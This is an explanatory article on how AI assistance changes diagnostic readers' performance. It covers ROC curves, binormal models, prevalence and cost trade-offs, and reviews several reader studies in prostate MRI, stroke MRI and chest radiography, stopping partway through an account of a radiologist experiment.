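# How AI assistance changes diagnostic readers: ROC curves, AI thresholds and automation bias

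## Readers, thresholds and ROC curves

A diagnostic reader is a clinician who interprets medical images, such as a radiologist reading mammograms, a pathologist reading tissue slides or an ophthalmologist reading photographs of the retina. AI software now analyses many of the same images. It may show the reader a score, mark a suspicious area or suggest which case to open first, and readers who see this output change some of their decisions. To measure the change, researchers compare readers' decisions with the AI's output in view (aided reading) and without it (unaided reading). They score both against a reference standard, the evidence they accept as the truth about each case, such as a biopsy, a period of follow-up or an expert panel's verdict. They can also score the AI alone.

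Most of these comparisons use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It comes from signal detection theory, which has roots in 1940s work on detecting faint radar echoes in noise. *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* (Metz, 1978), the classic account of the curve in medical imaging, presents it as a complete description of how right and wrong decisions change as the decision threshold moves.

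### Suspicion and threshold

Readers can rarely be certain from an image whether disease is present. A faint shadow on a mammogram may be a cancer or overlapping normal tissue, so the reader forms a degree of suspicion. *Modeling the Binary Task*, a chapter of an online textbook on observer studies, represents this suspicion as a number that cannot be measured directly and that rises with the evidence for disease. The reader calls a case positive if the number is at or above a threshold, and negative if it is below. Suspicion varies from case to case because some cancers are obvious, others are almost invisible, and some healthy tissue looks alarming. In this model, the threshold stays fixed once the reader has settled into the task.

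An AI that scores images can be described in the same way, except that people can inspect its score. The manufacturer or the hospital usually sets the AI threshold, the score at or above which the software marks, flags or recalls a case.

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader or the AI calls positive. Specificity is the share of non-diseased cases called negative, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity. An operating point is a pair of sensitivity and specificity values. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

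An operating point therefore reflects both a reader's skill and the reader's threshold for calling a case abnormal. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, Metz (2006) describes two hypothetical radiologists of equal skill, one of whom recommends a biopsy at the slightest hint of abnormality. That radiologist finds more cancers but sends more healthy women for biopsy. Someone who compared only their sensitivities would wrongly conclude that this radiologist was better at reading mammograms.

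### The ROC curve and the area under it

An ROC curve shows how a reader or AI performs at every threshold. It plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered, starting from one so high that no case is positive. The curve runs from the lower left corner, where both rates are zero, to the upper right, where every case is positive. The closer it bends towards the upper left corner, the better the reader or AI separates diseased from non-diseased cases. A reader who guesses lands on the diagonal. For example, calling one case in ten positive at random gives a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 10% each.

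Researchers draw an AI's ROC curve by moving a threshold across its stored scores. To draw one for a reader, they ask for a rating of suspicion as well as a decision, and treat each step of the rating scale as a possible threshold. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives 7-point and 100-point scales as examples.

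The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses the curve into one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Metz gives three equivalent definitions of it, as the average sensitivity over all specificities, the average specificity over all sensitivities, and the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-diseased one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a reader rates two diseased cases 5 and 3, and three non-diseased cases 1, 2 and 3. Pairing each diseased case with each non-diseased one gives six pairs. The diseased case scores higher in five and ties in one, so the AUC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

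In a study published in 1996 by Beam, Layde and Sullivan, 108 radiologists from 50 accredited US mammography centres read the same 79 cases, 45 of them with cancer. *Modeling the Binary Task* reports that sensitivity ranged from 47% to 100% and specificity from 36% to 99%, while AUC ranged only from 0.74 to 0.95. Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in the radiologists' thresholds. The comparison somewhat understates their differences in skill, because AUC's useful scale, from 0.5 to 1, is half as long as the other two. A gap between 0.74 and 0.95 is still a large difference in skill.

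The same measures describe the effect of an AI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, cites a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI examinations for clinically significant cancer. With AI assistance, their AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916. At one operating point, where a score of 3 or more on the standard prostate scale counted as positive, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%.

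### The equal-variance binormal model

In a simple model, the suspicion scores of non-diseased cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The scores of diseased cases follow N(d′,1), the same bell curve shifted to the right by d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). The larger d′ is, the less the two curves overlap. The size of d′ depends on the reader's skill and on how visible the disease is in the images.

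Let Φ(x) be the probability that a draw from N(0,1) falls below x, and let t be the threshold. Then:

- specificity = Φ(t)
- sensitivity = Φ(d′ − t)
- AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

The first line is the probability that a non-diseased score falls below the threshold. The second is the probability that a diseased score, centred on d′, falls above it. The third comes from subtracting a non-diseased case's score from a diseased case's score. The difference has mean d′ and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(d′/√2).

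A reader with d′ = 1.5 has an AUC of Φ(1.06), or 0.86. A threshold of 1.0 gives a specificity of Φ(1.0) = 84% and a sensitivity of Φ(0.5) = 69%. If the reader lowers the threshold to 0.75, halfway between the two means, both rates become 77% and the AUC stays the same. At the first threshold, Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity) = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, which is d′, so under this model a single operating point determines the entire curve.

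That convenience depends on the two groups' scores having equal spread, but according to *Binormal model*, a later chapter of the same textbook, most data sets fit better when the diseased scores spread more widely, with a standard deviation σ above 1. One operating point then no longer determines the curve, and the AUC becomes Φ(μ/√(1+σ²)), where μ is the mean of the diseased scores. A separation of 1.5 with σ = 1.5 gives an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.86.

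The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation of the scale that preserves the order leaves the curve unchanged. The scores themselves therefore don't have to be normally distributed. As Metz explains, the model requires only that some such transformation would make both groups' scores roughly normal.

Chance in the choice of cases matters more. *Modeling the Binary Task* simulates a reader with d′ = 1.5 and a threshold of 0.75, whose true sensitivity is 77%. The measured sensitivity was 91% in a sample of 11 diseased and 9 non-diseased cases, but 55% in a new sample of the same size. With ten times as many cases, the two results were 84% and 76%. When a study has only a few dozen cases, a reader who hasn't changed can easily seem much better or worse, which is one reason reader studies need careful design.

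### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive call

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often results are correct among people already known to have or not have the disease. A patient with a positive result instead wants to know how likely it is that the result is right. This probability, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people examined who have the disease.

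Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 100 of them (1%) have the disease. The reader from the example above, at a threshold of 1.0, calls 69 of the 100 positive and misses 31. The same reader also calls about 1,571 of the 9,900 people without the disease positive, so only 69 of the 1,640 positive calls, or 4%, are right. Negative calls are right 99.6% of the time, which is slightly higher than the 99% of all people screened who don't have the disease.

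In a specialist clinic where half of 10,000 patients have the disease, the same reader, with the same skill and threshold, makes 3,457 correct positive calls and 793 false ones, so 81% of the positive calls are right. A positive call multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here about 4.4. It raises the odds from 1:99 to 4.4:99 in screening and from 1:1 to 4.4:1 in the clinic.

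The table shows the results that other thresholds would give in the screening group. All four rows represent points on one ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.86.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct positive calls (of 100 diseased) | False positive calls (of 9,900 non-diseased) | Share of positive calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 50% | 93 | 4,950 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 77% | 77 | 2,244 | 3% |
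| 1.0 | 69% | 84% | 69 | 1,571 | 4% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 98% | 31 | 225 | 12% |

A prevalence of 1% is realistic. In GEMINI, a study of AI in breast screening, routine reading found 106 cancers, or 9.7 per 1,000 women, according to the Radiological Society of North America's Daily Bulletin. Simple accuracy is a useless measure at that prevalence because, as Metz points out, a system can be "99% accurate" by calling every patient negative.

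The same arithmetic applies to an AI's flags, so in screening most of them will be false alarms unless the AI's specificity is very high. Prevalence can also change the reader's threshold. A reader who knows that only five cases in a thousand are diseased will tend to want more evidence before calling one positive.

### Where the AI sits

An AI's effect on a reader depends on whether and when the reader sees its output. In its guidance on detection software, which marks suspicious areas for the reader, the FDA distinguishes two arrangements. In concurrent reading, the marks are available at any time during the interpretation. In second reading, the reader first interprets the case unaided, then sees the marks and may revise the first opinion. The reader makes the decision in both arrangements. The FDA warns of a "complex relationship" between output and clinician, in which the timing, number,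 size and shape of the marks may affect performance.

First Read, a newer tool from Aidoc, analyses chest radiographs and generates preliminary report text, so the reader starts writing from an AI draft (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, June 2026).

AI can also change the order of the queue, while a reader still opens every case. The definition of prioritization software in FDA's *Product Classification* covers devices that identify or prioritize time-sensitive images for review. The benefit is speed. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a hospital deployment in which the average time to report CT scans showing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, fell from 59.9 minutes to 47.6. The review also cites a simulation in which the average wait for critical chest X-rays fell, but the longest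 wait could grow unless the system had safeguards.

Removing low-scoring cases from the queue is more drastic than sorting them. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, call this rule-out, or "believe the negative". A case counts as positive only if it passes the AI's threshold and the radiologist then calls it positive. In the United States, a single radiologist typically reads each examination, so a ruled-out case might have no human reader. FDA-authorized imaging AI has therefore served mainly as an aid or a triage tool.

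Many European countries have two radiologists read each examination independently, and the AI can also take the place of one of them. The remaining reader forms a first opinion without seeing the AI's, so the AI cannot sway it. In one variant, the AI's reading counts as the second only when it agrees with the first reader, and disagreements go to a second human. In another, both humans read as usual and the AI then checks for cases they missed. The GEMINI investigators used one set of AI outputs to simulate 17 workflows, including alternatives of this kind (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

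Finally, the AI can decide alone. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that issues reports on normal breast screening examinations in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. The AI's own sensitivity and specificity fully describe the decisions patients receive only when it decides alone, which this software does only for examinations it reports as normal.

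We cannot tell from an AI's own AUC how its users will perform, because readers differ in which of its outputs they accept. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists using the same software for pulmonary embolism and found that some rejected half of its positive flags while others accepted nearly all of them. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists reached a balanced accuracy (which gives diseased and non-diseased cases equal weight) of 0.698 unaided and 0.743 with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 0.824.

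## Telling a better ROC curve from a moved threshold

AI can raise a reader's sensitivity in two ways. It can help the reader separate diseased from non-diseased cases, which raises the whole ROC curve. It can also make the reader more willing to call a case positive, which moves the reader along the same curve and lowers specificity. Both can happen at once, and sensitivity alone doesn't show which occurred.

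The binormal reader with d′ = 1.5 and a threshold of 1.0 has a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 84%. If the AI's prompts make this reader more suspicious, so that the threshold drops to 0.5, sensitivity rises to 84%, specificity falls to 69%, and the AUC stays at 0.86. If the AI instead makes disease easier to see, so that d′ rises to 2.0 while the threshold stays at 1.0, sensitivity also rises to 84%, but specificity stays at 84%. The table shows both cases for 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

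| Reader | d′ | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Diseased people found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 84% | 0.86 | 69 | 1,571 |
| Aided, lower threshold | 1.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 69% | 0.86 | 84 | 3,055 |
| Aided, better separation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 | 84 | 1,571 |

Readers find 15 more diseased people either way. The lower threshold adds about 1,480 false positives, or roughly 99 for each extra person found, while better separation adds none. A hospital could try lowering the threshold without AI, by asking its readers to act on weaker suspicions.

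If sensitivity and specificity both rise by more than chance would explain, the ROC curve must have risen, because moving along a single curve always trades one for the other. It is harder to tell what changed when one rises and the other falls. If the equal-variance model held, comparing d′ at the two operating points would show whether only the threshold had moved. Real readers often depart from that model, so researchers collect ratings and draw the curves with and without AI.

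### Building the aided and unaided curves

*Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm*, from the same online textbook as *Modeling the Binary Task*, works through ratings from a clinical study with 50 diseased and 60 non-diseased cases. The scale runs from 1 (definitely non-diseased) to 5 (definitely diseased).

| | Rated 5 | Rated 4 | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased cases | 22 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
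| Non-diseased cases | 1 | 2 | 8 | 19 | 30 |
| Sensitivity, counting this rating or higher as positive | 44% | 68% | 78% | 90% | 100% |
| False-positive rate, counted the same way | 2% | 5% | 18% | 50% | 100% |

Counting only the 5s as positive gives the first point on the curve, with 22 of 50 diseased cases and 1 of 60 non-diseased cases called positive. Counting the 4s as well gives the next point, and so on down the scale. Five ratings give four useful points, since the last one calls every case positive. Straight lines between the points complete the curve, and the area under it is 0.86. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that with continuous scores the curve has steps instead of sloping lines.

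The same readers also rate the same cases with the AI's output visible, usually some weeks before or after the unaided session, and researchers draw a second curve from those ratings. The gap between the two curves estimates how much the AI changes the readers' ability to tell cases with the condition from cases without it. Testing whether the gap is larger than chance would explain requires statistical methods that account for the same readers and cases contributing to both curves.

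Many studies use a scale of 0 to 100, which can produce far more points. Specialists disagree about whether the extra detail is real. Metz favoured fine scales, but *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm* recommends six levels. It cites experiments in which listeners could reliably identify only about five or six tones by pitch. It suggests that a radiologist using a 100-point scale may also think in a handful of levels and give ratings scattered around them.

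The ROC curve depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't move if AI merely makes a reader more confident, turning every 60 into an 80 and every 40 into a 20. A rise in average confidence on diseased cases is therefore poor evidence that a reader has improved.

The ratings in the table also show how the equal-variance shortcut can mislead. For the same ratings, it gives a d′ of 2.11 if 4s and 5s count as positive and 1.28 if everything from 2 up does. If a reader like this called cases positive at 4 and above when unaided and at 2 and above when aided, the shortcut would show a large loss of skill when only the threshold had moved. A model that lets the diseased scores spread more widely (μ = 2.17 and σ = 1.65) fits all four points much better and gives an AUC of 0.87.

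### Finding the point at which the reader acts

An ROC curve shows the trade-offs available to a reader, but only the one the reader chooses affects patients. The table of ratings doesn't show which one that is. Sensitivity is 78% if the reader sends cases rated 3 or higher for biopsy, and 68% if the reader sends only those rated 4 or higher.

The textbook's solution is to ask the reader two questions. The reader first decides whether the case is diseased, then rates confidence in that answer as low, medium or high. The yes-or-no answers give the operating point. Combined with the confidence ratings, they form a six-level scale, from a confident no to a confident yes, for drawing the curve.

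Other studies use a clinical scale whose scores are already tied to an action. In prostate MRI, readers score suspicion from 1 to 5 on the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS), and studies often treat a score of 3 or more as positive. *Methods for identifying changes in radiologists' behavioral operating point of sensitivity-specificity trade-offs* (Freedman, Osicka and colleagues, 2001) instead proposed using confidence ratings to infer the point at which each radiologist would have acted on a possible lung cancer, and then tracking how that point shifted when the radiologist saw a computer's output.

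A fixed cutoff on a numerical scale is simpler but less trustworthy. *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* reports sensitivity and specificity by counting marks scored above 50 out of 100. But 50 doesn't mean the same thing to every reader, and the same reader may use the scale differently once an AI score appears beside the image. That change would then look like a change in decisions.

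Even a carefully recorded operating point comes from a laboratory, where a wrong answer harms nobody. *Chapter 4 Ratings Paradigm* cites a study in which radiologists performed better in live practice than when they later read the same cases in an experiment.

### When the AUC and the decisions disagree

The AUC covers every possible threshold, so it can change because of thresholds the reader never uses. Suppose the reader in the example above calls cases positive at a rating of 3 or above. If AI assistance leads the reader to lower the ratings of all 19 non-diseased cases rated 2 to 1, and nothing else changes, the AUC rises from 0.86 to 0.90. The reader still makes the same calls, because those 19 cases were already called negative.

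Crossing curves cause a different problem. Suppose that the unaided reader has d′ = 1.5 with equal spread, and that with AI the diseased scores have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. This might happen if the AI makes some cancers obvious but leaves others as hard to see as before. The AUC rises slightly, from 0.86 to 0.87. Sensitivity rises from 31% to 50% at a specificity of 98%, but falls from 93% to 91% at a specificity of 50%. The curves cross at a specificity of 69%, so the AI lowers sensitivity for readers who call enough cases positive to fall below that specificity, which the AUC alone doesn't show.

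Equal areas can mislead in the same way. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* describes two electrocardiogram measures that both had an AUC of 0.74, although one may be better at low false-positive rates and the other at high ones. It recommends a partial AUC, the area over only the false-positive rates acceptable in practice. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes the stronger view that an overall summary is worthless if we already know on which side of the point where the curves cross the threshold will fall.

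Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, found that changes in AUC could conflict with changes in sensitivity and specificity. Ten radiologists read CT scans of the colon from 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps, with and without computer-aided detection. The paper focuses on five readers chosen to illustrate the problem. With the software, three of them gained 21 or 22 percentage points of sensitivity and lost 8 to 15 points of specificity, and the AUC fell for two of the three. Another reader gained no sensitivity and 4 points of specificity, but had one of the largest increases in AUC.

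Much of this conflict came from the ratings. The radiologists scored only suspected polyps, so the analysts had to enter zero for everyone else. That left only 15% to 47% of patients, depending on the reader, to determine the curve's shape. False positives were so rare (a median of two per reader without the software) that most of the curve was extrapolation. For one reader, directly comparing pairs of patients gave an AUC of 0.74, while two curve-fitting programs gave 0.92 and 0.95. When the researchers raised the scores of another reader's two false positives from 40 and 50 to 70, the fitted AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96, even though raising healthy patients' scores cannot improve the ranking.

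These failures are a good reason to distrust a fitted AUC when readers search for clear-cut abnormalities and make few false calls. They matter less in studies where readers rate every case and use a wide range of ratings.

Mallett and colleagues also argue that a gain in sensitivity counts even if it only reflects a lower threshold. They argue that a microscope also changes the threshold at which abnormal cells become detectable, and nobody considers that irrelevant. The comparison is weak because a microscope gives the viewer new information and would therefore raise the curve. But they are right that a change of threshold has real consequences, since more people with polyps have them removed. A lower threshold isn't evidence that the software helped anyone tell a polyp from a fold of normal colon, and whether it benefits patients depends on how much harm the extra false positives do.

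### Judging whether a trade is worthwhile

Let p be the prevalence of the disease. The average cost of errors per person examined is then:

p × (1 − sensitivity) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (false-positive rate) × (cost of a false positive)

Lowering the threshold a little reduces the first term and increases the second. It is worthwhile as long as the gain in sensitivity, divided by the rise in the false-positive rate, exceeds:

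((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

The slope of the ROC curve is the gain in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false-positive rate. It is steep at the lower left and normally flattens towards the upper right. The best operating point is where the slope equals a value set by disease prevalence and the costs of correct and incorrect decisions. *Chapter 11 CAD optimal operating point* credits this rule to Metz's 1978 paper and warns that the costs are hard to quantify.

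The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* illustrates the rule with a disease for which early detection adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years, so one miss is as bad as ten false positives. At a prevalence of 10%, the best slope is (0.9 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.90, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83% on the example's ROC curve. At a prevalence of 1%, the best slope is 9.9, and the best point moves to a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 99%. A stricter threshold is better when the disease is rare, even though here it misses more than half of the cases.

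Because the total cost is a simple weighted sum, we can use the same expression to judge a move between any two operating points, including points on different curves. The binormal reader who lowered the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 gained 15 points of sensitivity and lost 15 points of specificity, a ratio of 1. With the National Academies' costs, the move is barely worthwhile at a prevalence of 10%, where the ratio has to exceed 0.90, and clearly a mistake at 1%.

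People with other values would reach the opposite verdict. Mallett and colleagues cite a survey in which women would accept 500 false positives in mammography for one additional cancer found. At a prevalence of 1%, the required ratio of sensitivity gained to specificity lost is then only 99/500, or about 0.2, and lowering the threshold is easily worthwhile. When an AI raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, people who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether it has helped.

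A better ROC curve can also change the reader's best operating point. In the equal-variance model, the slope of the curve at threshold t is exp(d′t − d′²/2). If the best slope is 9.9, a reader with d′ = 1.5 should work at a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 98.9%. If AI raises d′ to 2.0, the best point has a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 98.4%. So a small loss of specificity can be a sensible response to better information, and does not by itself show that AI has made the reader careless.

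### Prostate MRI: a higher curve

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) is the 61-reader study in which the AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916. It grew out of PI-CAI, an international project to develop and test AI for prostate MRI. Of the 360 men in the study, 122 had clinically significant cancer. Each reader assessed 60 examinations once with AI and once without, with a four-week break in between. The AI gave them a map of suspicious areas and a score from 1 to 10. The ROC curves came from the readers' 0-to-100 ratings of each patient, and the operating point came from their PI-RADS scores.

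At a PI-RADS score of 3 or more, sensitivity rose by 2.5 percentage points and specificity by 3.4, so the average reader did better however one weighs a miss against a false positive. The readers also improved overall at two stricter cut-offs, so the benefit did not depend on the choice of cut-off.

The averages changed little, but individual readings changed often. Readers gave a different PI-RADS score in 33% of the 3,660 pairs of readings. They changed 278 negatives to positives and 330 positives to negatives, so aided readers called slightly fewer examinations positive. They still found more cancers. AUC rose by 0.053 for non-experts and 0.018 for experts.

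Some features of the study favoured the AI. Three of the four hospitals had also supplied cases used to set the AI's scoring scale, and 84% of the examinations came from one manufacturer's scanners. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, a smaller study of a commercial product, found no such benefit. Six readers assessed 100 consecutive patients, 26% of whom had significant cancer. The AUC was 0.87 with AI and 0.86 without, sensitivity was 0.87 with AI and 0.89 without, and specificity was 0.73 in both cases. With so few cancers, the study probably couldn't rule out a gain as small as the one in PI-CAI, but it doesn't support assuming that every prostate AI will produce one.

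### Stroke MRI: a higher curve and a lower threshold

Jeong, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, tested a much less specific AI. Diffusion-weighted MRI shows recent strokes as bright spots, but very small or very early ones are easy to miss. Five readers assessed 250 cases with and without the software, four weeks apart. The cases included 170 strokes, 130 of them selected because they were small or early, and 80 patients whose scans showed no stroke. On these cases, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 50.0%. The readers gave a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score from 0 to 4.

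With AI, the readers' average AUC rose from 0.848 to 0.927 and their sensitivity from 74.6% to 90.6%, but their specificity fell from 88.8% to 84.0%. The average reader found about 27 more of the 170 strokes and raised about 4 more false alarms among the 80 patients without a stroke.

The equal-variance model gives a rough estimate of how much each mechanism contributed. If the readers had only moved along their old curve until specificity fell to 84.0%, sensitivity would have risen to about 81%. The remaining 9 or 10 points must have come from a higher curve. If the diseased scores vary more than the non-diseased ones, the lower threshold explains even less of the gain.

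The readers gained about 3.3 points of sensitivity for each point of specificity they lost. If 10% of patients have a stroke, that trade is worthwhile as long as missing a stroke is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and few doctors would dispute that it is. At a prevalence of 1%, a miss would have to be about 30 times as bad.

The average conceals very different responses to the same software:

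| Reader | Sensitivity, unaided → aided | Specificity, unaided → aided | AUC, unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first-year radiology resident | 71.2% → 88.2% | 96.3% → 88.8% | 0.854 → 0.938 |
| 2, first-year radiology resident | 82.9% → 89.4% | 88.8% → 91.3% | 0.896 → 0.937 |
| 3, first-year neurology resident | 68.2% → 84.7% | 92.5% → 90.0% | 0.815 → 0.884 |
| 4, third-year neurology resident | 87.6% → 95.9% | 72.5% → 58.8% | 0.884 → 0.925 |
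| 5, neuroradiologist | 62.9% → 94.7% | 93.8% → 91.3% | 0.791 → 0.951 |

Reader 2 improved in both sensitivity and specificity. Reader 4 was already the most willing to call a stroke and became more so, gaining 8 points of sensitivity but losing almost 14 of specificity. Reader 4's AUC rose as much as Reader 2's, so someone looking only at AUC would conclude that the two had benefited equally.

The readers rejected most of the AI's false marks, so they kept a specificity of 84% even though the software's was 50%. Of the 42 cases with false marks, 9.5% to 26.2% led to a false-positive call, depending on the reader. Artefacts where the brain meets the skull produced many false marks, but these rarely misled anyone. The marks that misled readers tended to be in places where small strokes are common, such as the internal capsule, a band of nerve fibres deep in the brain.

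The benefit in a hospital would probably be smaller. Four of the five readers were trainees, and none of them knew the patients' symptoms. The original hospital reports on the same cases had a sensitivity of 80.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, so doctors in routine practice raised fewer false alarms than the study's readers did with or without AI. One author works for JLK, which makes the software.

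### Chest radiographs: faster reading on the same evidence

Readers can become faster and more confident without diagnosing more accurately. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 crossover study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read radiographs from 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI systems, with 14 days between sessions. They looked for five kinds of finding, including fluid around the lungs, collapsed lungs and nodules.

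Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. No system consistently improved accuracy. For fluid and nodules, several pairings of radiologist and AI became less accurate because false positives increased. Lowering the threshold without moving to a higher ROC curve would produce this pattern, although accuracy figures can't prove that this happened. When few patients have a finding, even a real gain in sensitivity barely changes overall accuracy.

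The reference standard may also have hidden some benefit. It consisted of the final clinical reports, with CT findings where available. If a radiologist and an AI spotted a nodule that the original report had missed, and the patient had no CT scan, the study would have counted the nodule as a false positive.

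## How a reader combines an AI score with their own judgement

ROC curves drawn with and without AI show whether readers improved, but not how they used the AI's output. A reader who forms an opinion and then sees an AI score must decide how far to move towards the score. Bayes' rule gives the ideal adjustment, and researchers can measure how far real readers depart from it.

### Adding evidence in log odds

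The rule is simplest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A reader who puts the chance of disease at 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives this score to diseased cases than to non-diseased ones. If the ratio is 8 and the evidence is entirely new to the reader, the odds become 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

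log odds after seeing the AI = own log odds + log of the AI's likelihood ratio

The AI score is usually a probability, and its likelihood ratio depends on how common the disease is. If 15% of cases are diseased and the AI's probabilities are accurate on average, a score of 59% has a likelihood ratio of about 8. Even a score of 30% is evidence for disease because it is twice the starting rate, and its likelihood ratio is 2.4.

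The addition goes wrong when the reader has already counted some of the AI's evidence. The reader and the AI usually examine the same image, and both may be reacting to the same faint shadow. The correct ratio therefore compares only cases that look alike to the reader. Suppose the reader puts a case at 20%. Among all the cases this reader would put at 20%, the ratio is how many times more often the AI gives this score to those with the disease than to those without it. If the ratio is 4, the correct odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%. If the AI has picked up only what the reader has already weighed, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 20%.

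The correct ratio can fall below 1 even when the score, taken alone, supports disease. Suppose a reader sees a dense patch in the lung, puts the chance of disease at 60%, and then sees an AI score of 30%. That score is above the 15% starting rate. But if diseased patches this dense usually get much higher scores, the reader should lower their 60% estimate.

### What overlap does to accuracy

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each have several separate clues about a case, where the person already has a share λ of the AI's clues. If the two are equally accurate, the ideal weight on each one's evidence is 1/(1 + λ), which falls from 1 with no overlap to 1/2 with complete overlap. If the AI is less accurate than the person, and the person already has all its clues, the ideal weight on the AI's evidence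 is zero.

The table shows the binormal reader's AUC with help from a weaker AI, calculated from the model's formulas. The reader has d′ = 1.5 and an unaided AUC of 0.856, and the AI has d′ = 1.0 and an AUC of 0.760.

| Share of the AI's clues the reader already has | Ideal weights | Full weight on the AI, overlap ignored | Quarter weight on the AI, overlap ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
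| Half | 0.870 | 0.868 | 0.865 |
| All | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.854 |

If the AI and the reader pick up on entirely different clues, a reader who gives the AI's score a quarter of the weight it should get achieves only half of the possible gain. If the reader already sees every clue the AI uses, giving the score full weight makes the reader worse than having no AI at all, because the shared clues count twice and outweigh those only the reader noticed. Giving it a quarter of that weight avoids most of the harm. Teaching readers to trust an AI more could therefore help or harm them, depending on how much the AI adds to what they can already see.

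Kong and colleagues also show that when a person and an AI share much of their evidence, a more capable AI can make the person less accurate if they ignore the overlap, because they count more evidence twice.

### A model with two weights

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, describe real readers by adding a weight to each part of the ideal rule:

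log odds after seeing the AI = b × AI evidence + d × own log odds

The AI evidence is the log of the AI score's likelihood ratio. A reader gives this evidence weight b and their own judgement weight d. An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds. If b is below d, the reader under-weights the AI relative to their own judgement, which the paper calls automation neglect. If b is above d, the reader over-weights the AI, which the paper calls automation bias. This is narrower than the term's usual meaning, which covers any tendency to follow wrong automated output.

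A reader who neglects overlap makes a separate error by treating the AI's score as independent of their own evidence. In the formula, they then use the score's likelihood ratio among all cases instead of its likelihood ratio among cases that look alike to them.

These errors have different consequences. If a reader gives their own judgement its proper weight (d = 1) and only under-weights the AI, seeing the AI score never makes the decision worse on the evidence available. The reader's belief moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If that smaller move is enough to change the decision, the full move would have changed it too.

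Over-weighting the AI's evidence can do harm by leading a reader to act when they shouldn't. For example, a reader might put the chance of disease at 20% and act only if it reaches 50%. If the AI's new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the chance should rise to 43%, which is below the reader's threshold. With b = 2, the reader counts the evidence twice, arrives at 69% and acts.

Neglecting overlap can be even worse, because it can move the reader in the wrong direction, as with the dense patch and the score of 30%. The paper proves that if a reader neglects overlap, then for any values of b and d, some combinations of evidence will lead to a worse decision with AI than without it.

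### The experiment with 227 radiologists

To find out which errors readers make, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each finding on a list.

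The researchers showed radiologists each X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate the AI was and looked at 50 example cases with its output. For each finding, they then used a slider to give a probability and, unless they had ruled the finding out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

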